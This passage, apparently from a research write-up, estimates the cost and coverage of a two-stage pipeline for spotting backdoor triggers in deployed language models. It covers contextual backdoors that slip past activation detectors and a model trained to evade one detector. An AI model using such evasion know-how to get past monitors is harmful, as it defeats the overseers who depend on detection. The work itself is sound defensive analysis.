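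*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) describes a sampler that matches SGLD's accuracy with about half the minibatch size. The smaller minibatches would save only about 1% of the language-model detector's time, because gradient steps take up so little of it. The sampler also stays stable at larger step sizes, which could save more time by making successive draws less alike, so that fewer would be enough.

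### A two-stage deployment

For Gemma, scoring a million responses a day at 12 s each would take 12 million GPU-seconds, enough to keep about 139 H100s busy all day. Llama would need about 300. With 250 draws instead of 1,000, Gemma would need about 35.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then calculating the coupling score only for the responses it flags as suspicious. If the detector flagged 1% of responses, calculating their coupling scores would require about 1.4 GPUs. The detector itself would require about 1.2 GPUs at 0.1 s per response, for a total of about 2.5.

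The coupling score can't catch an anomaly that the first stage doesn't pass on, and activation-based detectors did badly on some of the backdoors. The next table gives estimates of how many triggered responses would reach the second stage on Gemma, assuming that normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves with equal spread. The threshold is set by the share of normal responses passed on.

| Backdoor | First-stage detector | AUROC | Reach second stage if 1% of normal responses do | If 10% do |
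|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 4,096 training samples | TED | 0.972 | 65% | 92% |
| Trained to evade detection | TED | 0.910 | 33% | 73% |
| Contextual | TED | 0.761 | 9% | 39% |
| Contextual | Better Mahalanobis detector | 0.581 | 2% | 16% |

If the first stage passed only 1% of responses to the second, the system would catch at most 9% of the contextual triggers, however well the coupling score works. Passing 10% would raise that limit, but the second stage would then need about 14 GPUs.

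An attacker could also train a model to evade the first stage. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained the model with the second backdoor in the table to get low scores from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector's AUROC was only 0.660, while TED, which the training did not target, reached 0.910. A first stage that compares gradients might be harder to evade this way, but nobody has reported testing one in this role.

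Using two stages also complicates the choice of alarm threshold. Normal responses that the first stage flags for the second may also have unusually low coupling scores, so a threshold based on ordinary trusted samples could produce too many false alarms. The defender should calibrate the second stage on trusted samples that the first stage would flag. If the first stage flags 1% of trusted samples, a set of 313 would yield only about three for calibration, and getting 313 flagged samples would take about 31,000 trusted ones.

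The defender could also send a random 1% of all responses straight to the second stage, which would require another 1.4 GPUs. If a trigger appeared in 500 responses a day, this sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, however normal their activations looked. But if the trigger appeared only once, the sample would have a 99% chance of missing it.
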